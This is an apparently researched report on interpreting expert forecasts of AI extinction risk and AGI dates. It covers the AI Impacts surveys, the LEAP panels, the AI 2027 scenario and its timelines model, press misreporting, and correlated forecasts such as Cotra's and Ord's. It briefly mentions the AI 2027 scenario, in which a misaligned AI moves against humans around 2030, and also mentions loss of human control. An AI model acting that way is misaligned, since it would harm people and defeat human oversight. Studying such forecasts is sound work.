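Grace offers a good deal of evidence against response bias. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. She also compares the response rate with those of other surveys. It is normal for a list of that size, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got only 4 percent. This comparison is less useful because a sample can be biased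 even when the response rate is normal.

Her best evidence is that people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions. AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, but people already interested in the subject can't have produced the 5 percent by themselves.

Still, the median could be too high if the people who didn't reply were less worried than those who did. In 2023, about 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If the share among nonrespondents were below about 49 percent, only nine percentage points lower, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5 percent. The true median could easily be 2 or 3 percent, and a 2019 survey of researchers with a similar question found 2 percent. A true median of zero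 is much less plausible. On the 2022 figures, about 55 percent of nonrespondents would have had to answer zero, compared with 25 percent of respondents.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspects that busy senior people often do. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But their answers were similar to those of other respondents, with 59 percent giving at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure was lower, 48 percent, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field. Mitchell also objects that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well worry about different things.

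Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thinks many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, and he objects to having to assume that HLMI will be built. The second objection is fair for the question behind the original "half", which does make that assumption. But the medians are just as high for the three extinction questions, which are about "future AI advances" and don't require respondents to assume that HLMI will ever exist.

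Dietterich also illustrates the bias that Grace has to rule out, since he refused because of his opinions. She knows of a few such cases. In 2024 she invited people who had declined the survey to explain why, and two of the twelve who answered mentioned worries about the effects of this kind of research. Twelve answers out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common this is.

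Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions ask about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics point to the survey's funding, some of which came from organizations in effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Grace answers that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of the survey's money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The published wording and data are a better reason to worry less about the funding, because anyone can inspect the questions for slant and Adamczewski could reanalyse the answers.

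The most important objection is that respondents were guessing. AI Impacts told people its 2022 questionnaire would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". Dietterich doubts that most respondents did anything like a careful risk analysis. Grace doesn't claim that they did. She thinks the results are useful mainly because they disprove what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That conclusion holds despite nearly all the problems with wording and response rates, because it requires only that a substantial number of researchers are worried, whereas the claim that the risk is 5 percent requires far stronger evidence.

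### Whether 5 percent means 5 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with the public raises a more basic doubt. Giving participants examples of rare events and asking for answers in a "1 in X" format lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about 600,000. If AI researchers are equally sensitive to the format, their 5 percent estimate is weak evidence of what they believe.

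*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that a similar effect might apply to its respondents to some extent. Grace doubts it is large. She points out that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if they all meant something tiny. If seeing examples of rare events made people realize that the risk is minute, those who had thought most about AI should have given the lowest numbers. But on the extinction questions their median was 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought least.

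The first two points show that respondents weren't simply rounding up, but people with no settled view could still sincerely answer "5 percent" to one question and "1 in a million" to another. The third point is weaker than it looks because, as the paper acknowledges, worried people spend more time thinking about AI. Two of the paper's tables also conflict on this point. In one, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. In the other, the median for people who had thought more is 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10. The 71 percent figure would support the third point much more strongly, but it isn't reliable evidence until AI Impacts has explained the conflict.

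AI Impacts could easily test the effect of the question's form directly by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" format, with and without the examples. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that many AI researchers take the risk seriously when asked about it, and that the exact percentage depends partly on how the question is asked.

### The newer expert panels

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results, so the latest figures from the series date from October 2023. The AI Impacts FAQ describes the 2024 results as "coming soon", and Katja Grace said the same in July 2025 in reply to a forum post asking for more recent surveys, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

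Officials can find more current forecasts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It regularly collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public. Its May and June 2026 questions covered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

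| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The new 10 percent in the table is the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, assuming that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A careless headline could omit that condition. The figure also can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' figures, because its definition of catastrophe includes an event that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far less severe than extinction, but excludes futures in which people lose control to AI and survive.

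LEAP's date for AGI is conditional too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports in a heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. That median date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), not 50. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, about seven years after the date in the heading. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

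The panel also shows some sign of underestimating how fast AI will progress. In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the round closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The dispute over 23 percent

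The best-known LEAP figure comes from its first round. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Critics then noticed that, instead of a probability, the institute had asked for the percentage of LEAP's panelists who would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened.

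Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely. If it happens, they expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 10 percent to choose it by mistake or out of enthusiasm. The average expected share is 26 percent (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10), but the most likely share is 10 percent. The forecaster could therefore give either answer, and neither is the 20 percent that readers want. Many respondents probably overlooked the wording and gave their own probability, as at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing.

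The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It asked about panelists' choices because anyone can count the votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, while there is no objective way to settle whether progress was "rapid". Its researchers also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions, and the critics accepted this point. But this was one of the figures readers were most likely to quote, and nobody can now tell which question respondents thought they were answering.

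Another of the critics' complaints applies even to the corrected version. Respondents had to choose the best match among three scenarios, so the answer "slow" also covers every future with less progress than the slow scenario describes. In that scenario, household robots can already load a dishwasher in some homes.

A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked each participant directly for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Economists on average gave 61.4 percent to moderate and rapid progress together. This is a real probability, though participants still had to fit every possible future into one of the three scenarios.

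### Another 10 percent

A separate 2026 study produced another figure that could easily be confused with the old claim about extinction. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) defines "catastrophic" here as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a very expensive software failure that hurts nobody could qualify. The estimates also assume that nobody acts to reduce the risks. With practical measures in place, the number of risk types at that level falls to 5.

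LEAP asked its experts about an overlapping threshold that is easier to meet, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16 percent chance by 2031. With eighteen risks of 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs would be about 85 percent if they were independent (1 − 0.9^18), and as little as 10 percent if they always occurred together. The two groups of experts therefore disagree widely about the next five years, unless the MIT panel's risks overlap heavily or its assumption that nobody acts accounts for most of the difference.

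## Reading a date: AGI by 2027

In policy debate, the expected date for AGI became fixed at 2027 rather than the 2047 given by the big surveys. The 2027 date came from a handful of people writing in 2024 and 2025. They were not all predicting the same thing, and some of them thought AGI would probably arrive later.

### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He got the year by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases.

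He began with the four years between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), when, in his comparison, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, added a gain of about the same size each year. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", which on these trends grows about tenfold a year and 10,000-fold in four years.

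Aschenbrenner allowed for uncertainty in both trends and expected growth of three to six orders of magnitude between 2023 and the end of 2027. His best guess was about five, close to his estimate for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a chatbot use a computer and work on one task for weeks. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of that size could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job.

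The first steps are ordinary extrapolation, which anyone can check against later data. The last step is an analogy that converts an amount of computing into a human age, and nobody knows whether the next five orders of magnitude will add as much ability as the last five did. A reader could therefore accept every trend line and still think AGI unlikely by 2027. The date is the year the lines reach a certain height. It is neither a median nor a mode, and "strikingly plausible" isn't a probability.

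### What company leaders had in mind

The introduction to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those predictions cover any date up to 2030, and the three executives don't share a definition of AGI.

Anthropic named an earlier date, but for "powerful AI". Dario Amodei described this in a 2024 essay as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this claim precise enough to test. Its author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but would have liked a sharper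 definition and intermediate predictions. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 percent.

Company leaders have a better record than that suggests, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had mostly been a bit too optimistic. Developments that company leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. If the same ratio applied to a two-year forecast made in March 2025, "early 2027" would mean some time between early 2027 and early 2031, but nobody has tested the ratio over that length of time.

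### What the year meant in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its coding early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, also gives the later dates: most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030.

Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2024, when the group started its first draft. Eli Lifland confirms in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they set the story's pace by that median. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, as the launch post acknowledged, and Lifland's was 2031. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat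 longer". Lifland has since recalled the group's most likely years less precisely, as mostly around 2027 or 2028.

On the day *AI 2027* came out, its lead author thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive after 2027. This is consistent with the scenario's date because the most likely year can come well before the median. Lifland also says that a story with specific events can help readers think, but that each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true.

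### How the timelines model worked, and what critics found

AI 2027 backed its story with a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of a leading company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. One of the simulation's two methods used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes.

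The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of work and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. They gave about 40 percent weight to steady doubling and about the same to an accelerating curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The table shows the central case for both curves, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

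| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Time if doubling is steady | Time if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The full model then added a few months for the system to become cheap and subtracted time because AI would speed up the research. It drew its inputs at random from ranges and repeated the calculation many times to produce a spread of dates.

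Critics concentrated on the accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the whole endless series takes 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the curve reaches a horizon of any length within that time. The starting horizon hardly affects the forecast. When someone reran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times too short, the forecast still peaked in mid-2026 and had a median of 2035.

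A curve that breaks down eventually can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the model switched to a different method once it reached the required horizon. But the date depended heavily on the 10 percent, which the model used as a fixed value with no range around it. The reasons given for that figure were thin. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

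The authors preferred their second method, which estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests and then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work. The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected that the model had left things out, and in August 2026 he judged that his estimate had been closer to the truth than the model's. Readers who took the published curves for the authors' beliefs therefore got a date that Lifland thought was too early.

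The authors corrected several errors but rejected the conclusion that the model was worthless, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the simulation. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the simulation had, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point.

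### How the two authors' dates moved

These are the medians for AGI by the group's current standard, which requires AI to match top human experts.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2020 | About 2050, then 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
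| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Near the end of 2027 | Near the end of 2027 |

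The oldest entries are rough because Kokotajlo's 2070 and 2050 are reconstructed from the chances he gave for 2040, and his first 2030 was for a "point of no return". The April 2026 dates come from subtracting the year-and-a-half shift that the group reported. The last row is approximate because *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a range covering all its authors' estimates, a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2028.

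Automated Coder is an earlier milestone and needs its own table. It is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median for Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

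*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives the middle 80 percent of each August distribution. Kokotajlo's runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. A newspaper that printed only "November 2027" and "January 2030" would show a gap of about two years and omit the larger difference, which is that Lifland gives a one in ten chance that the milestone is still more than 40 years away.

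The shift in April 2026 shows how much these dates depend on judgment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new measurements had led both men to expect METR's time horizon to double faster, in Kokotajlo's case every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this decision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

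By August the group preferred another measure, coding "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2x, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

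The starting value is a guess, though. METR had measured between 1.04x and 1.2x but believed this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. With the other two inputs unchanged, lowering the starting value from 4x to 1.2x moves the date from autumn 2027 to spring 2029.

Two people can also use the same model and reach different dates, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do. Writing for AI Futures Project, Lifland says that, apart from the model's explicit settings, most of the gap between their Automated Coder dates comes from a "pure vibes-level difference" over how far today's coding agents are from that milestone. After that point, they differ most on how quickly they think AI will improve at choosing good research directions.

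The August update also changed the question. Until then the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and its authors had assumed different things. All its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past the end of the year. The overall chance for 2027 is then 42 percent (0.6 × 0.7), so whether the forecaster calls the milestone more likely than not in 2027 depends on whether the forecast allows for a slowdown, even if their view of the technology stays the same.

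### The seven-year delay that never happened

In January 2026, soon after the new model came out, newspapers reported that the forecast had moved dramatically, from 2027 to 2034. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

AI Futures Project reviewed the coverage and found the same mistakes in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. All four compared the group's old most likely year with 2034, a date from the new model. They also treated 2034 as Kokotajlo's opinion, but the model's website used Lifland's settings by default, as stated in a note on the page. The 2034 date was also for superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI.

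The date on the website came from running the model once with every input set to its median. It wasn't Lifland's median, and the result of such a run need not match the median of many runs. Suppose a milestone needs both better chips and better algorithms, and each independently has an even chance of being ready by 2030. Running the model once with both medians gives 2030, but the chance that both are ready by then is only 25 percent, so the median for the milestone is later.

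Comparing like with like gives much smaller changes between April 2025 and January 2026.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new model output, as in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The changes in the last two rows are calculated with "2028" and "2031" taken as the middle of those years. The modes, or most likely years, moved even less, by about one year, if the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses is a fair guide to early 2026. That forecast has a median of 2030 and a mode of 2028.

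The reporters were right that the forecasts had lengthened, and two and a half years is a substantial revision in nine months. But they reported Kokotajlo's revision as nearly three times its actual size, and they implied that he had originally been confident about 2027. *Inc* went further and claimed in a headline that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, though even in the scenario's worst ending, AI doesn't attack people until about 2030.

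The group wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any mistake. The wrong version was still circulating in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had never been 2034, and by October he had shortened his forecasts twice. His latest median for Automated Coder was November 2027.

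### Whether the title invited the misreading

Someone who sees a forecast called *AI 2027* will assume that the authors expect AI to do something decisive in 2027, and has to read much further to learn that both Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI would probably come after 2027. The caveats were there from the start, in the launch post, a footnote and a table of the authors' overall views. But the plain explanation in the foreword came more than seven months after publication, when the scenario had already reached a huge audience.

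A scenario needs dates, and *AI 2027* described the year its writers thought most likely. A title that stated their uncertainty would have attracted fewer readers and perhaps less argument. Lifland has conceded that the group might have signalled its uncertainty more strongly, but he worried that too many caveats would make it less credible to readers who take a caveat for a lack of confidence. This problem is real, but it doesn't explain why the year had to be in the title, since the story would have been just as concrete with the dates only in the text.

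The November 2026 update again has a title that is more definite than its forecast. The full title ends with the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the forecast in the text assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and puts the odds of AGI before 2028 at close to even. "After all" also suggests that the original forecast was for 2027, which is the misreading the group spent January correcting. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, journalists will be able to quote the title accurately as a failed prediction.

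### Where AI stands against the scenario in December 2026

For most of 2026, progress ran behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75 percent. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories also gave 75 percent, and the median prediction was at 84 percent.

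In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. The scenario's account of early 2026, when coding automation takes off, had held up well, but its account of the middle of the year had not. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made a major push to acquire chips, though Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones, close to the scenario's six. Security at Anthropic and OpenAI was also weaker than at the scenario's fictional company.

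METR, reporting from inside Anthropic, then estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project converts this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI, which matches 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). By this measure, AI's speed-up of research is about five months ahead of the scenario.

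"Behind" in August and "ahead" in November are compatible because they refer to different things. The August figure combined many measures. Public attention was the biggest miss, but the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was also well behind most of the others. The November figure covers only that speed-up. The result could also be much less striking, since the same conversion gives about 1.2x at the low end of METR's range and 2.4x at the high end.

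Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Their simpler extrapolations put it between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate.

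A change of this size in three months calls for some caution about the new date. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. If METR is right, the model was badly wrong about the recent past, and Lifland and colleagues say they have no firm explanation yet. Keeping only the runs that happen to fit the unexpected result doesn't fix whatever made the model wrong.

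Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings but thinks people are now updating too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and has no bearing on what happens after that. Many people who expect AGI to take decades already accept that AI could automate research. They doubt it would then quickly master everything else, because progress in other fields may depend on collecting real-world data. The AI Futures Project's model treats that step as more AI research, so the report can't settle the disagreement. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration.

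This objection is stronger against "AGI in 2027" than against "a superhuman AI researcher in 2027", and many readers will treat the two as the same claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, puts the probability of the second at somewhat under 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but worries that some people have begun to treat that date as the baseline. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

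As of December 2026, AI has not reached AGI by the scenario's definition, and the year in its title has not yet begun. Public attention, Chinese policy and company security have changed more slowly than the scenario described. The speed-up of AI research, on which the scenario's 2027 events depend, seems to be further along at one leading company than the scenario described.

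## Checking whether agreeing forecasts are independent

Officials are likely to trust a date for AGI more when several forecasters give it. Their agreement is good evidence if each forecaster could have gone wrong in a different way. But if they borrowed the date from each other or calculated it from the same measurement, one mistake could make them all wrong.

Statisticians have a formula for how much agreement is worth. Suppose n forecasts are equally reliable, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The correlation is 0 if one forecaster's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. The average of the n forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

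n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Another ten of the same kind would barely change this (20 / 12.4 also rounds to 1.6), and even a million would be worth less than 1.7. One extra forecaster whose errors had nothing to do with the others' would raise the total to about 2.6, provided that person's forecast got enough weight in the average.

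Correlated errors also make a group look surer than it should. Suppose each of the ten is typically wrong by ten years. With a correlation of 0.6, their dates would typically fall only about six years from the group's average. An analyst who assumed independence would divide those six years by the square root of ten and conclude that the average was typically off by about two years, when its typical error would be eight.

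The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure r for AGI dates until AGI arrives and the forecasts' errors are known. But officials can look for causes of correlation by tracing where each forecast came from.

### From Cotra's model to other people's forecasts

Much of the forecasting of the early 2020s derives from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then when a developer could afford it.

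Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used biology to make six guesses at how much computation it would take to train a system that has it. Three of the guesses differ only in the "horizon", which is roughly how long a system must work before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it.

| Starting point | Calculations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
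| Everything a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of seconds to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Everything nervous systems computed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
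| All of these are far too low | Higher | 10% |

For the second question, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would keep growing until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, largely because she had come to think automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world.

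In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew on Cotra's model for the summary figures in his blog post *AI Timelines*, which shares its name with the later discussion between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His table of sources lists estimates of about 50 percent by 2055 from Cotra's model, about 50 percent by 2060 from a survey of AI researchers, and 13 percent by 2060 from a much more cautious calculation based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky called Cotra's method the best available for making a best guess.

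In 2021, Eli Lifland held roughly the same figures as Karnofsky. AI Futures Project's history of its authors' views quotes him saying so, and his 2060 median for that year comes from that quote. Cotra's 2050, Karnofsky's 2060 and Lifland's 2060 amounted to one model, one survey and some judgment about how far to trust the model and the survey, though an official who came across all three dates might have counted them as three forecasts within a decade of each other.

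Lists of forecasts can hide these connections. A review by Epoch AI lists ten forecasts, with Cotra's model, Cotra's personal estimate and Karnofsky's estimate in separate rows. Epoch AI aggregates the models separately from the personal judgments, and warns that people may have used the models to form their judgments. But anyone who just counts the rows will count Cotra's work at least three times.

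The influence also went both ways. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to an Astral Codex Ten passage collected on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, reading Davidson's work was one reason Cotra moved to 2040. That was a sensible response to a better model, but it means the agreement between Cotra's new date and Davidson's is little evidence that either is right.

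Cotra's and Davidson's models both underestimated growth in the effective computing power behind AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that they expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when the real figure was about 10.7-fold. Twelve tenfold increases take about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent in the models. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and had openly acknowledged doing very little research on this part.

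Having six biological starting points didn't help, because they all depended on a similar assumption about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten points out that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the model's date. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer measurements into Davidson's model for a 2025 review, it gave 2030.

### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10. He warned readers not to treat his estimates as precise or completely objective, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 percent.

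The estimate also wasn't independent of other experts' views. Ord started from what he took to be the expert community's general view, that AI able to outperform people at almost every task had about an even chance of arriving within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if such AI arrives. Citing Ord and a survey of AI researchers as separate sources counts some of the researchers' opinions twice.

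Michael Aird discussed the book's figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). He justifiably deferred to Ord, writing that merely learning Ord's views moved his own quite significantly toward them, because Ord was clearly intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. Aird also thought people should publish their "independent impressions", meaning what they would believe if they set other people's opinions aside, especially since he knew of no other set of estimates nearly as comprehensive as Ord's.

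In the comments, Aird wrote that a later estimate close to Ord's might show that Ord was about right, or it might reflect anchoring or an information cascade, in which people follow earlier judgments and so add little information of their own. The nearest comparison he knew of was an informal 2008 survey that gave a roughly similar figure for AI, but that survey came from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked.

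Aird later collected as many figures as he could in *Database of existential risk estimates*, partly because he worried that people were anchoring on the few they knew. He put a blank spreadsheet before the database so readers could write down their own estimates before seeing his collection.

Two people can also give the same number without agreeing. Aird couldn't tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 included deliberate misuse of AI, or AI that destabilizes nuclear deterrence. Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10 percent covers only power-seeking AI, and only until 2070. Carlsmith appears more worried than Ord, since he sees at least as much risk in about half the time.

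### METR's trend as a shared input

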